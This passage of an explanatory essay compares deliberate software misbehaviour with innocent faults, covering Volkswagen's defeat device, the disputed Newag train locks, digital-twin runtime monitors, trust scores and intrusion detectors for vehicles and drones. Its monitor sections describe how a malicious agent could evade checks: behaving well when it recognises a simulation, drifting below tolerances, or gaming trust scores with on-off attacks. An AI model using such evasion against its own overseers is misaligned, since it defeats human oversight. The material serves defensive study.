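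The company's later guilty plea supports him. In the statement of facts that the US Department of Justice attached to the plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that six supervisors below the management board, along with other employees, had agreed to deceive regulators and customers, beginning in about May 2006. The supervisors had realised that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new American limits and attracted enough buyers. Volkswagen pleaded guilty on 10 March 2017 to three felony counts, including obstruction of justice, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

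### Changing the test slightly

Computer scientists call such programs doped. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) uses the term for software with functions that work against the interests of its user or society, and over which the user has little or no control. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that the diesel scandal was possible because regulators used a single, precisely defined test, which made it trivial for programmers to recognise.

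An inspector can therefore drive almost the same test and see whether the emissions stay almost the same. A simplified version of the rule, which researchers call robust cleanness, is:

if d(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then d(o, o′) ≤ κₒ

Here i is the speed schedule of the official test and i′ is the altered schedule. The emissions from the two drives are o and o′, and d measures the difference between the two schedules or between the two emissions results. If the speeds differ by no more than κᵢ, the emissions must differ by no more than κₒ. The tester chooses both tolerances in advance.

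*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) applied this to a diesel car and the European test cycle of the time. One altered drive stayed within 15 km/h of the official speeds and changed NOx by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre. Another, with speeds that rose and fell in waves, stayed within 14 km/h but raised NOx by 404 milligrams per kilometre, from about 180 on the official cycle to about 584, which broke the rule.

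The car also emitted less carbon dioxide on the wavy drive than on the official one. Carbon dioxide is a good measure of how much fuel an engine burns, so the extra NOx did not come from burning more fuel.

This is strong evidence that the emission controls worked much less well just outside the official test, but it does not show why. An engineer who tuned a controller only to pass the official cycle might get a similar result without writing code to recognise that cycle. The rule's advantage is that everyone knows the tolerances beforehand. A manufacturer that has accepted a margin of 15 km/h cannot later describe a difference of 14 km/h as unexpected driving conditions.

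The EPA drew a similar lesson and, a week after its notice, told all carmakers that it would add tests to look for defeat devices. Grundler told Congress that the agency intended to be unpredictable.

### Trains that stopped in other companies' workshops

In Poland, the first signs of trouble appeared in spring and summer 2022, after Lower Silesian Railways had sent some of its Newag Impuls trains to SPS, an independent workshop, for servicing. Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains* says that reports of mysterious failures in four serviced trains appeared that June.

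According to RAILTARGET, SPS already had two trains stuck and wanted to tow one of them out of the way with another that still ran. When staff coupled the two, the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls then stopped in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements.

Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RAILTARGET reports that 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand zloty a day. It hired Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security experts, to examine the software.

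After about two months, Dragon Sector said it had found instructions in the software written to disable the trains. One stopped a train from moving again after it had stood still for more than ten days. Some trains also had a lock that kept them from leaving particular places in Poland, including the service halls of Newag's competitors.

Newag rejects these findings. It told the news site Onet that third-party interventions had caused the problems and that it had reported them to the authorities, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). Rollingstock World's *Newaggate* reports that the company says it detected outside interference in 2022 and announced that somebody had hacked and modified the software. Newag wanted the trains that Dragon Sector had examined taken out of service because they might be unsafe. Dragon Sector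 says it did not alter the code.

A safety system and a hacker are different explanations, but both could be true if the system was reacting to the hacker. Newag would then need to show what the system detected and why immobilising the train was the right response.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Janusz Cieszyński, a former Polish minister, confirmed to Onet that Dragon Sector informed the authorities in May 2023. Gizmodo's *Polish Train-Bricking Scandal Reportedly Kept Under Wraps by Government Officials* cites a later Onet report that put the first contact about a year before the story became public in December 2023. Cieszyński said that the case was under investigation, but he treated a suspicion as a fact, as the sheriff in Oldsmar had, when he wrote that Newag had used a "cyberweapon" against its own customers.

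Poland's competition office opened a case on 7 December 2023, and prosecutors in Krakow were also investigating. Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector at the Warsaw District Court. According to Krechetov and Savenkova, in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, the company alleged defamation and copyright infringement and demanded €1.37 million. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains.

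The copyright proceedings began on 28 August 2024. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the manufacturer now accepts that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software. If so, the group did not plant the locks it described. The concession does not show who did, or whether Dragon Sector interpreted the code correctly.

No judgment in the lawsuit and no criminal charge over the trains appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the central allegation remains disputed. Unlike Volkswagen, which admitted what its software did, Newag has made no such admission.

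### How a planted condition resembles somebody else's mistake

If Dragon Sector is right, the conditions chosen to trigger the failures explain why they looked so much like bad workmanship. A train in daily service seldom stands still for more than ten days, but a major inspection can easily take that long. The trains would therefore fail after another company had taken them apart, and the obvious suspect would be that company, or a part it had fitted that was incompatible with the manufacturer's software. An observer who had not read the code would classify the case as a third-party component problem.

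Two possible causes came together in these trains: a different workshop had serviced them, and they had been standing for a long time. To separate these causes, the railway could have looked for trains with only one of them:

| | Stood for less than ten days | Stood for more than ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Serviced by another workshop | Fails only if the work was bad | Fails under either explanation |
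| Not serviced | Runs under either explanation | Fails only if the software has an idle-time rule |

The railway could easily have tested whether bad servicing was to blame by leaving a train untouched on a siding for 11 days. If the train then did not start, bad servicing could not be the reason. A flat battery might still explain a single failure, so the railway would have needed to check the battery and repeat the test.

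The idle-time rule does not explain why the train towing another one stopped, because that train had just been running. A lock tied to the workshop's location might explain that failure, but so might an electrical fault in the towed train. A location lock needs its own test, such as moving an unserviced train into the workshop.

The effect of Volkswagen's planted condition looked like the effect of a changed environment. Moving a car from the laboratory to the road changes the temperature, the wind and the way people drive, and any of these can affect emissions. The company could point to these real differences and had only to claim that they were large enough to explain the higher emissions. The altered test cycles can expose the planted condition because they exclude most of those differences.

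### A trigger without an engineering purpose

The best place to start looking for intent is the condition that triggers the behaviour. American law takes this approach to emission controls, requiring manufacturers to list and justify every device that adjusts them in response to something it senses. The law accepts some innocent reasons for weakening the controls, such as protecting the car from damage or accident, or starting the engine.

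Volkswagen's use of the steering wheel fits none of these. An engine may need protection when it is too hot, but the steering wheel's angle doesn't show how hot the engine is. A car can have an innocent reason to recognise a test stand, because only some of its wheels may be turning there and the stability control could mistake this for a skid. That would justify changing how the brakes work, but not how the car treats its exhaust gas.

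The reported ten-day rule in the Polish trains is easier to defend. A manufacturer might reasonably want someone to check the batteries and brakes of a train that has stood unused. But it would normally describe such a check in the manual and tell the driver why the train will not move. The missing documentation is therefore more suspicious than the rule itself, though carelessness could also explain it.

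A lock tied to a competitor's workshop is much harder to explain. Train software can need location data, for instance to announce the next station. A location lock could also deter thieves, but a thief is unlikely to take a train to a workshop its owner has hired.

### A match with somebody's interest

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States but could not make one that both met emissions limits and appealed enough to buyers. Newag competes with independent workshops for servicing contracts, so it could gain if trains failed while those workshops were servicing them.

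A manufacturer's profit from a breakdown is weak evidence of intent by itself, because somebody profits from almost every breakdown. In an invented example, one in 100 unexplained breakdowns is deliberate, and the manufacturer profits from all the deliberate ones and 30 per cent of the others. Learning that it profits from a particular breakdown raises the probability of intent only from 1 to about 3 per cent. If investigators then find a rule that stops the machine at competitors' addresses, and such a rule occurs in every deliberate case but in only one in 1,000 of the others, the probability rises to about 97 per cent.

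That calculation assumes that the manufacturer delivered the software with the rule in it, which Newag disputes. The other side also has interests, since SPS was paying penalties for late trains, would benefit if the fault lay with Newag, and was paying Dragon Sector. These interests don't justify dismissing the findings, but they are a reason to have somebody independent repeat the analysis.

### Code that names its condition

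Code can also specify when it is meant to act. Volkswagen's second calibration was only for official tests, and the locks Dragon Sector describes target particular workshops. By contrast, a timing fault like the one in Tesla's cars depends on circumstances that no programmer wrote into the code.

Volkswagen's calibration survived three generations of engines and somebody worked on it, so it is hard to explain as a forgotten test mode. According to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), prosecutors alleged that a 2014 software update, which the company presented as a fix for warranty problems, really used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more accurately. Programmers do write test modes for honest reasons and sometimes forget to remove them, which might excuse a calibration that appeared in one model for one year.

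The list of workshops could likewise have begun as part of a maintenance log, which might record where each train had been, but keeping such a log doesn't require stopping the train. If Dragon Sector has described the code correctly, the remaining innocent explanation for Newag is that somebody else added it.

Investigators could check this as in the Jeep case, by comparing the software in the trains with the versions that Newag archived before delivery. They should include Impuls trains that no independent workshop has ever serviced. If the archived versions contain the locks, outside interference after delivery cannot explain them. If they don't, Newag's account becomes much more credible, provided that nobody has altered the archive. That condition matters because Volkswagen's general counsel acknowledged in court that employees had deleted computer files and other evidence even after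 the company had admitted using a defeat device (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

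## Comparing an agent with its digital twin

Regulators and experts examined Volkswagen's cars and Newag's trains only after years of use. In 2019, Cioroaica and colleagues proposed comparing an agent with its digital twin while the agent runs, to catch misbehavior within a fraction of a second. The host system downloads the twin, a simplified model of the agent, along with the agent and feeds the twin live data.

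In the group's earlier design, the twin controlled the machine after passing its tests in simulation. In the 2019 version, the agent controls the machine and the twin serves as the agent's specification. The agent can then be far more complicated than the twin, as long as its decisions stay within the twin's limits. A runtime monitor compares the two without relying on how the agent works inside, so engineers can check the monitor itself thoroughly.

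### One braking decision

The method has two checks. The validity check tests whether the twin's decision would be safe, and the conformity check compares the agent's actual decision with the twin's. In an example with invented numbers, a car in a platoon is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), 20 metres behind a lorry and 20 metres ahead of another car, when the lorry starts to brake at 3 m/s².

1. The host gives the twin the current speeds and gaps. The twin's output is a range: the agent should brake at between 3 and 4 m/s², and should decide within 100 milliseconds.
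2. The host simulates what would happen at each end of that range. If the car waits 100 milliseconds and brakes at 3 m/s², it loses 2.5 metres and stops 17.5 metres behind the lorry. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and the car behind does the same 0.3 seconds later, the car behind loses 7.5 metres and stops 12.5 metres away. Nobody crashes, so the twin passes the validity check.
3. The range becomes the agent's specification. The monitor checks the agent's real command and the time it took, a pair that Cioroaica and colleagues write as (decision, Δt).

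A simulated crash in step 2 would have triggered the fail-over behaviour before the agent's command took effect. In the paper's example, fail-over disconnects the agent and stops the car.

The car takes more than eight seconds to stop, so a host that needs the result in 50 milliseconds must simulate the scene about 170 times faster than real time. The models must be simple enough to run at that speed but accurate enough to be useful. Cioroaica and colleagues state both requirements but do not test whether a real car could meet them.

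In the conformity check, the monitor might meet any of these commands:

| Agent's command | Time taken | Monitor's response | Result if the agent had stayed in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 m/s² | 60 ms | None | The car stops safely |
| 1.5 m/s² | 60 ms | Fail-over | The car hits the lorry |
| 2.8 m/s² | 60 ms | Fail-over | The car stops about 11 metres behind the lorry |
| 3.4 m/s² | 140 ms | Fail-over | The car stops safely |

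The last two commands are harmless. Braking at 2.8 m/s² is gentler than the range allows but sufficient, and the car travels only one metre in the extra 40 milliseconds. If the monitor reports these commands as malicious, it raises false alarms. A range starting at 2.6 m/s² would accept the third command, but it would also allow a malicious agent to stop just 1.5 metres from the lorry.

The two checks protect against different tricks. A dishonest supplier could deliver a twin with a range from 0 to 9 m/s², so that almost any command would conform. The validity check would reject that twin because its range includes not braking at all, which leads to a crash in the simulation. The supplier could instead deliver a good twin with a malicious agent. The twin would pass the validity check, but the agent would fail the conformity check as soon as it misbehaved. To get past both checks, an attacker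 would have to do harm within the permitted range or in a situation that the models leave out.

### Why the twin has to be simple

The host can run many copies of the simulation at once. Suppose it simulates every situation 999 times for each time the car meets it on the road, and a malicious routine in the twin activates at random. The routine will first appear on the road in only about one case in 1,000.

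This advantage disappears if the twin can recognise the simulation and behave well there, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. Cioroaica and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent this for software in general. They therefore suggest restricting the twin to something like a value table, which cannot contain a hidden program because it only lists the expected range of outputs for each combination of present and past inputs.

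However, value tables grow quickly. With 50 steps for speed, 50 for the gap and 20 for the lorry's braking, a table needs 50,000 entries. Including the three previous readings of each raises that to 50,000^4, or about 6 billion billion. A practical table would have to use much coarser steps or ignore most of the past, and either would mean allowing wider ranges.

A value table also cannot find a pedestrian in a camera image. It needs a processed input such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead", and the paper does not explain where that would come from. If it came from the agent's own vision software, any pedestrian the agent failed to detect would also be missing from the twin's data, so the twin would not call for braking either. In the Tempe crash, a twin fed with the paths that Uber's software predicted for Elaine Herzberg would have detected little wrong until the last two seconds. A separate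 pedestrian detector would solve this problem, but any mismatch between the two detectors could cause a false alarm.

In their 2022 paper on collaborating robots, Cioroaica and colleagues looked for a less restrictive solution. Engineers can hide the passage of time from software by running it in a sandbox, but this takes a lot of computing power when the simulation has to be fast. They instead propose separate, specialised twins for the agent's timing, functions and messages. Each is simple enough to run quickly and, they hope, too limited to detect that it is in a simulation.

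### How the proposal handles the five innocent causes

The 2019 paper gives only brief answers to its own list of innocent causes.

For hardware timing, the paper proposes recording events in both the agent and the twin and using "time elasticity", which presumably means running the simulation faster or slower than real time. Comparing the events could reveal a missing video frame or two messages that arrived in the wrong order. But the paper also requires the monitor to treat every late decision as potentially malicious. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the harmless benchmark of Teper and colleagues could pass after one restart and fail after the next. Their time-stamped version had an almost constant delay, so engineers could set a limit slightly above it and take any breach seriously. A time limit therefore works best after engineers have made the host's timing predictable.

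Defining clear interfaces for third-party components and recording the data that cross them would let investigators look for the cause of a bad decision. The validity check should also help, since it simulates the other components along with the agent. A joint simulation of Uber's software and Volvo's City Safety could have shown that both might send commands to the brakes. It would probably have missed the interference between their radars, which happened in the air rather than at a software interface.

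The host records the state of the car and its surroundings at the start of each simulation, which makes later changes in the environment or operating context easier to detect. This record does not show whether the twin is still accurate after a change. The validity check concentrates on the most probable changes in the environment, and a large blackout would hardly be one of them. Even if the blackout had been included, a twin of a single Waymo car would have waited for remote staff just as the car did.

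A simulation with the new trajectory could have saved Ariane 5, but only if the digital twin had copied the conversion to a 16-bit number. Engineers simplifying the software for the twin might well have left the conversion out, especially as nothing on the rocket used the result.

The comparison is hardest when the agent learns. The paper suggests generating the agent's specification while the system runs, using data from the twin's simulations. This specification can keep up with the agent only if somebody also updates the twin. Suppose the host rebuilds the twin every week from the agent's recent braking behind a lorry, and allows 0.3 m/s² above or below the average. An agent that learns to brake more gently, going from 3.5 to 3.3 m/s² in a month, raises no alarm, but a saboteur who reduces the braking by 0.1 m/s² every week also goes undetected, because each step is smaller than the tolerance.

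The validity check would eventually catch this saboteur. After seven weeks, the average is 2.8 m/s² and the range extends down to 2.5, at which the simulated car hits the lorry. A slow change that never leads to a simulated crash would escape both checks. For example, the agent could leave a slightly longer gap each week behind a rival company's lorries, until driving in the platoon saved no fuel. The host could keep the original twin and compare the agent with it to reveal the total change, but an agent that had learned normally for a year would also differ from that twin, just as a retrained model gives different outputs from its predecessor.

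### Interfaces and internal states

Cioroaica and colleagues designed the method for agents that can affect each other's internal states only through well-defined interfaces. Their introduction describes an attack that breaks this condition. In a row hammer attack, a program accesses a computer's memory in a special pattern until neighbouring memory cells lose their charge, which can alter another program's data. A malicious agent could corrupt an honest one this way without sending it a message, and the monitor would then report the honest agent.

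The monitor also compares only inputs, outputs and timing, because both the agent and the twin are supplied as black boxes. The paper leaves internal states for future work, although investigators of the Tempe crash relied on them.

Their 2022 paper makes the outside record more detailed. The monitor would log the order, type and name of the events at an agent's interface and mark those that affect another component, such as a command to speed up. An investigator could then see which command came first, but still not why the agent issued it.

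According to the 2022 paper, engineers could not yet tell trusted adaptations from planted failures, and this monitor has the same limitation. It treats a deviation as a sign that something has changed inside or around the robot and triggers a response if the deviation is "unwanted", but the paper gives no general rule for recognising an unwanted deviation. The group was still building the system at the time and planned a qualitative study of feasibility, followed by a quantitative study.

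In *Predictive Simulation for Building Trust Within Service-Based Ecosystems*, Cioroaica, Daoudagh and Marchetti apply digital twins to online services that connect to cars. Each twin describes which requests a service accepts and how it responds. If the simulation rejects a series of requests but the real service carries them out, the supplier may have improved the service, or a logic bomb may have gone off, and the business owner has to find out which. If the simulation accepts the requests but the real service fails, they warn that the cause need not be an attack.

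Their terms are easy to misread. They call the harmless improvement a "true positive" deviation and the logic bomb a "false positive", but security engineers normally call a detected attack a true positive.

They also warn about communication delays. In the braking example, a 60-millisecond round trip to a cloud computer would use more than half the time allowed, so the simulation would have to run in the car. They reserve the cloud for cases in which response time is not crucial.

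### Safety rules in drone twins

Later work moved from agents inside a car to separate machines that meet each other. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) describes two delivery drones that have to share airspace. One drone sends the other its digital twin as a declaration of its intended behavior. The second drone then compares the first one's actual flight with that declaration.

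The paper mainly adds a way to choose what goes into the twin. Engineers work through the drone's control actions and ask when each would be dangerous, for instance if the drone performs it at the wrong time or not at all. They turn the answers into rules, such as a minimum distance of 40 metres from other drones. The resulting twin is a state machine, a model that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them under stated conditions. Its 23 states include turning left, keeping a distance and emergency braking. If a drone breaks its declaration, the response is to avoid it, slow down or stop.

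Rules of this kind can prevent some false alarms. One rule tells a drone to keep a greater distance in bad weather, so another drone that has received its twin need not treat the extra distance as suspicious. But the rules don't cover every innocent deviation. If two drones are 42 metres apart and a gust pushes one of them three metres towards the other, the pushed drone breaks the 40-metre rule even though its software has no fault. The other drone should move away, but Iqbal and colleagues also treat agreement between declared and actual behaviour as a measure of honesty. By that measure, a drone in a gust or with a broken speed sensor would look dishonest.

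The evaluation is a worked example with no measured error rates, so it does not show how often the comparison would be wrong in flight.

### Trust scores

A monitor that can only answer yes or no has to pass or fail an agent after every small deviation. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* warns that a very sensitive comparison may report a well-behaved agent just because its declared behaviour was slightly inaccurate. It recommends collecting evidence over a long period, which can reveal patterns that a single deviation does not.

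In *Conceptual Framework for Adaptive Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems*, Halasz and Buhnova turn such evidence into a trust score between 0 and 1. They borrow the idea of permissions from mobile phones, where an app may have access to the camera but not the contacts. In their system, an agent gains or loses access to parts of the car as its score changes.

Their example is a city that requires every self-driving car to run an agent enforcing its speed rules. Other cars have had poor experience with the agent, so its reputation is only 0.4. It passes all the simulated tests, which gives it 1.0 for simulation. The car takes the average:

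(0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

A score of 0.7 gives the agent access to the car's position and speed limiter. The agent behaves as its twin predicts, and its score rises to 0.85, which also gives it access to the cruise control. At 0.9, it is allowed to change lanes. When the car's sensors detect an obstacle ahead, the simulation shows that the agent would stay in its lane to maintain the minimum speed, which conflicts with the car's collision avoidance system. The score drops to 0.8 and the agent loses control of lane changes, so the car can steer around the obstacle.

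The scheme reacts to a predicted conflict before it happens, which would have been useful in Uber's Volvo. But the average is a weak point, because an agent that gets full marks in nine checks and zero in a tenth still scores 0.9. That is enough to change lanes in this example, even if the tenth check was for pedestrians. A dormant logic bomb would not lower the score until it went off. Halasz and Buhnova chose the average for simplicity and leave open how best to combine the evidence. Their scheme is a concept that they had not yet built.

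Cars can also share scores. In a second example, one car tests a platooning agent fully, and two others use its result to skip some of their own tests. This saves time, but a mistake by the first car affects all three.

A dishonest agent can manipulate its score in several ways, which *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* lists as trust attacks. Some of them resemble innocent behaviour:

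- In an on-off attack, an agent alternates between good and bad service so that its reputation never falls too low. If each good action adds 0.01 to the score and each bad one subtracts 0.1, an agent can misbehave once in every 11 actions without losing any trust. A loose cable could produce the same pattern.
- In whitewashing, an agent with a bad reputation leaves and rejoins under a new identity. An honest supplier that replaces a faulty agent with a new one also starts with a clean record.
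- In bad-mouthing, several agents give an honest one bad ratings. The city's speed agent might owe its score of 0.4 to such a campaign, to a real defect, or to cars that did not work well with it.

Choosing a starting score for newcomers poses a similar dilemma, because a high score makes whitewashing worthwhile, but with a score close to zero an honest newcomer may never get the chance to prove itself.

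### Drones labelled trusted or malicious

*Trial by Twin* (Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi, 2025) moved from worked examples to simulated tests with a swarm of delivery drones. Their research group, Lasaris at Masaryk University, summarises the method in *Trust Management between Systems*. The data came from AirSim, a drone simulator, and included the health of each drone's sensors and how central the drone was in the swarm's network. The drones shared their predicted and actual behaviour. Machine-learning models used these data to estimate how well the swarm was coordinated, and in each round the system labelled every drone "Trusted" or "Malicious".

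The team tested the system against various attacks on trust. According to Lasaris, support vector regression was effective at estimating coordination, and random forests and support vector machines were useful for assigning the labels. The summary does not name the attacks or give any error rates. It also doesn't mention any tests with harmless deviations, such as a gust of wind, a late message or a drone that has just learned a better route.

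Such a test matters because a drone with a broken sensor is neither trustworthy nor malicious, but has to be labelled as one or the other. Since the data include sensor health, a fault could even make the "Malicious" label more likely.

A system can have high overall accuracy and still mistake many faulty drones for malicious ones. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 drones, of which ten are malicious and 100 have harmless faults. A system correctly labels all ten malicious drones and all 890 healthy ones, but labels half of the faulty drones malicious. If "Trusted" counts as the right label for a faulty drone, the system is 95 per cent accurate, yet 50 of the 60 drones it labels malicious are only faulty. It would get a perfect score on a test that used only healthy and malicious drones.

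Related research also concentrates on attackers. *TRIBES* (2026), another system that uses twins to protect drone swarms, reports high accuracy and few false alarms in detecting compromised behaviour. Readers would need to know how many of its harmless test cases involved faulty drones to judge how well it separates faults from attacks. Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova, in *Trust Management Framework for Multi-Robot Systems*, acknowledge that a robot may misbehave unintentionally, but they develop their framework from attack scenarios. In one, a robot deliberately reports a false battery level, and the others compare its report with its past record and other sources. The comparison could expose the wrong number, but a robot with a defective battery gauge would send the same number by accident.

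### Containing a deviation and assigning blame

A host system can contain a deviation even when it is unclear whether anybody intended it. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, does this by pairing a complex controller with a simple, verified one that can take over. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) traces the idea through later robot software to ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft. The paper's own design for drone and vehicle swarms puts the last line of defence outside the digital domain, which could help if an attacker took over the software.

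Halasz and Buhnova object that switching completely to a safe mode is too crude when a host is only partly sure about an agent. In their city example, the speed agent may simply be out of date and never tested with modern collision avoidance systems. The host stops it from controlling lane changes but lets it keep the speed limiter, and nobody has to decide whether the agent is malicious. If the host has misjudged the agent, the restriction does little harm. But gradual restriction would be too slow for an agent that brakes at 1.5 m/s² behind a braking lorry, so a car would also need an immediate fail-over.

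Containment can cause harm. Waymo's stopped cars blocked fire engines, and Tesla's first response to false braking left some drivers without emergency braking. Designers have to weigh the danger of a deviation against the danger of the response, and neither danger depends on anyone's motive.

Blame depends on motive, but a comparison with a twin shows only that, at a certain moment, the agent's command fell outside a certain range or came too late. Investigators could use that as a starting point if the host had also saved the inputs, the timing and the exact versions of the agent and the twin. To establish motive, they would still need the kind of evidence that exposed Volkswagen, such as a condition in the code with no engineering purpose.

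Lowering an agent's trust score both restricts the agent and blames it for the deviation. Suppose one car in a platoon notices a deviation, lowers the agent's score and passes the new score to the other cars, which then restrict the agent too. This is a reasonable precaution. But if the first car's slow computer caused the deviation, the agent now has a bad reputation in cars where it works properly, and its supplier may lose business because of somebody else's hardware. The first car could instead send the others the agent's command, the permitted range, the delay and the type of computer. The other cars could still take precautions, and engineers comparing the reports could discover that the agent only deviates on that type of computer.

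## Telling faults from attacks: detectors on vehicle networks and robots

Many detectors for vehicles and robots predict something much simpler than a digital twin does, such as where a drone should be in one second or when the next message should arrive. They add up the differences between prediction and reality over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

This approach is closely related to fault detection in industrial plants. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that attacks are harder to detect than faults because an attacker can use knowledge of the system to deceive the detector.

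### A drone in a gust of wind

A common way to add up the differences is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

Here rₜ is the difference between the predicted and measured values at time t, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. Sₜ is the running total, and the detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The total never falls below zero, so a long calm period cannot push it so low that it hides a later problem.

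In this invented example, a detector checks a drone's position once a second with an allowance of 0.5 metres. A gust hits the drone from the fourth second to the sixth:

| Second | Difference r (m) | r − k | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 (gust) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 (gust) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 (gust) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
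| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 5.1 |

With a threshold of 4, the detector raises a false alarm in the fifth second, and raising the threshold to 6 prevents this. But the total falls by only about 0.2 per second after the gust, so another gust within the next 25 seconds would set off the alarm even at the higher threshold.

Now suppose the air is calm and somebody tampers with the position readings, making the difference 0.7 metres every second. The total grows by 0.2 a second, passing 4 after 21 seconds and 6 after 31. If the tampering stops after 25 seconds, the detector with a threshold of 4 catches it, but the one with a threshold of 6, which raised no alarm during the gust, misses it.

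Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but delays detection, a trade-off that *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes. Adding up the differences at least makes it possible to detect a small, lasting change. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), detectors that look for obvious inconsistencies between a drone's sensors respond well to sudden jumps but can go a long time without raising an alarm while a reading drifts slowly.

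### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

Engineers usually decide how many false alarms they can accept and set the detector's threshold to match. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for calculating that threshold from the properties of the system and its noise when there are no faults or attacks.

A false-alarm rate that looks low can still be a nuisance. A detector that checks a robot ten times a second and is wrong in 0.1 per cent of checks raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. That figure holds only while the noise matches what the engineers described. If they measured it on calm days, a windy week will bring more false alarms than they planned for. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports this problem for small drones, where vibration, temperature changes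 and electromagnetic interference either hide false navigation signals or cause false alarms.

### Identifying a control unit by its clock

Some detectors monitor the timing of messages instead of their content. A modern car has dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, for systems such as the engine, brakes and steering. Most cars connect them with a network called CAN. A CAN message carries a number that indicates its meaning and priority, but nothing that identifies its sender. An attacker who takes over the entertainment unit may therefore be able to send messages that appear to come from the brakes.

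*Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016) describes a way to recognise the sender anyway. Each unit times its messages with its own quartz clock. The clocks run at slightly different speeds, and CAN does not synchronise them. If a unit's clock is slow by 100 parts per million, each 20-millisecond interval between its messages lasts 0.002 milliseconds too long, and after 1,000 seconds the unit is 100 milliseconds behind.

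The detector estimates this lag from the arrival times and fits a straight line to it:

O = S × t + e

O is the accumulated lag, t is the elapsed time, and S is the slope of the line, which measures how fast the clock drifts. The error e is the difference between the measured lag and the line. While the same unit keeps sending the message, e stays near zero. If another unit starts sending it, the lag grows at a different rate and e moves away from zero. A cumulative sum of these errors, measured in standard deviations, then passes the threshold, which Cho and Shin set at 5.

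The clocks of four units in a 2013 Honda Accord drifted by about 78, 96, 200 and 266 parts per million. Recordings from a Toyota Camry and a Dodge Ram also showed distinct drifts, except that two units in the Toyota drifted at 334 and 345 parts per million, too close to tell apart reliably. In such cases, the detector checks whether the moment-to-moment clock fluctuations of two messages rise and fall together, as they do when both messages come from the same unit. In the Toyota, the correlation was 0.99 for two messages from one unit and 0.03 for messages from the two units with similar drifts.

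To measure false alarms, Cho and Shin recorded 30 minutes of traffic from the Honda, about 2.25 million messages, and used it to build four sets of 300 attacks. The hardest attacks to detect were those in which one unit took over another's messages without changing their timing. The detector found all of these with a false alarm rate of 0.055 per cent. When it also used the second check, it raised no false alarms.

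The detector makes a decision after every 20 messages, or every 0.4 seconds for a message that arrives every 20 milliseconds. If 0.055 per cent is the false alarm rate per decision, each such message would cause a false alarm about every 12 minutes. The Toyota's network carried 39 regular messages, and a detector that monitored that many at the same pace would raise a false alarm about every 19 seconds, so the second check is essential. Half an hour without a false alarm is encouraging but short. If false alarms occur at random, a detector that averages one every ten minutes would still go 30 minutes without one about 5 per cent of the time.

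The design also allows for one innocent explanation, that a message arrived late because the network was busy. Before reporting an intrusion, the detector checks whether other traffic came just ahead of the message. It cannot allow for every innocent explanation. A mechanic who replaces a broken brake unit also replaces its clock, and the new unit would look like an impostor until somebody updated the detector.

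### Warm engines and false alarms

Temperature was a bigger problem, because a quartz clock's speed changes slightly as it warms, and the electronics in a car warm up at different rates. After a Volkswagen Polo had been driving for half an hour on a 15 °C day, temperatures in its engine compartment ranged from 26 to 84 °C.

Later experiments repeated the clock method at several temperatures and found that a difference of 10 °C was enough to make the identification fail. On the test boards, a message that arrived every 50.675 milliseconds at 20 °C arrived every 50.7 milliseconds at 70 °C, a change of about 490 parts per million, or 10 parts per million for each degree. Two of the units in the Honda differed by only 17 parts per million, so warming one by two degrees could make it look like the other if its clock were as sensitive as those on the boards. Cars may well have more stable clocks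 than cheap test boards, but temperature changes could still cause the same kind of error. A unit that heats up after the engine starts on a winter morning can look as if another unit had taken over its messages.

One remedy is to measure each clock's drift at many temperatures and compare a message's timing with the drift expected at the current temperature. This reduces false alarms only if the detector can estimate each unit's temperature well. Jeong, Choi and colleagues also had to allow for temperature in *Adaptive Controller Area Network Intrusion Detection System Considering Temperature Variations*, where they look for a malicious unit in the electrical signal it produces.

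In the 2016 experiments, the detector could tell one clock from another, but it could not tell a new sender from an old one that had warmed up. Adding temperature to the model fixes this, but engineers can make such a fix only for innocent causes they know about.

### Sensors that may be wrong for a moment

Duration can also help tell faults from attacks on robots, because many harmless faults are brief. A satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel and regains it at the other end. A wheel slips in snow and then grips. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that tolerates these brief faults and raises an alarm only when a sensor is wrong too often.

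It describes each sensor with three numbers:

- ε, the largest error that still counts as a correct reading
- w, the number of recent readings to consider
- e, the number of wrong readings allowed among those w

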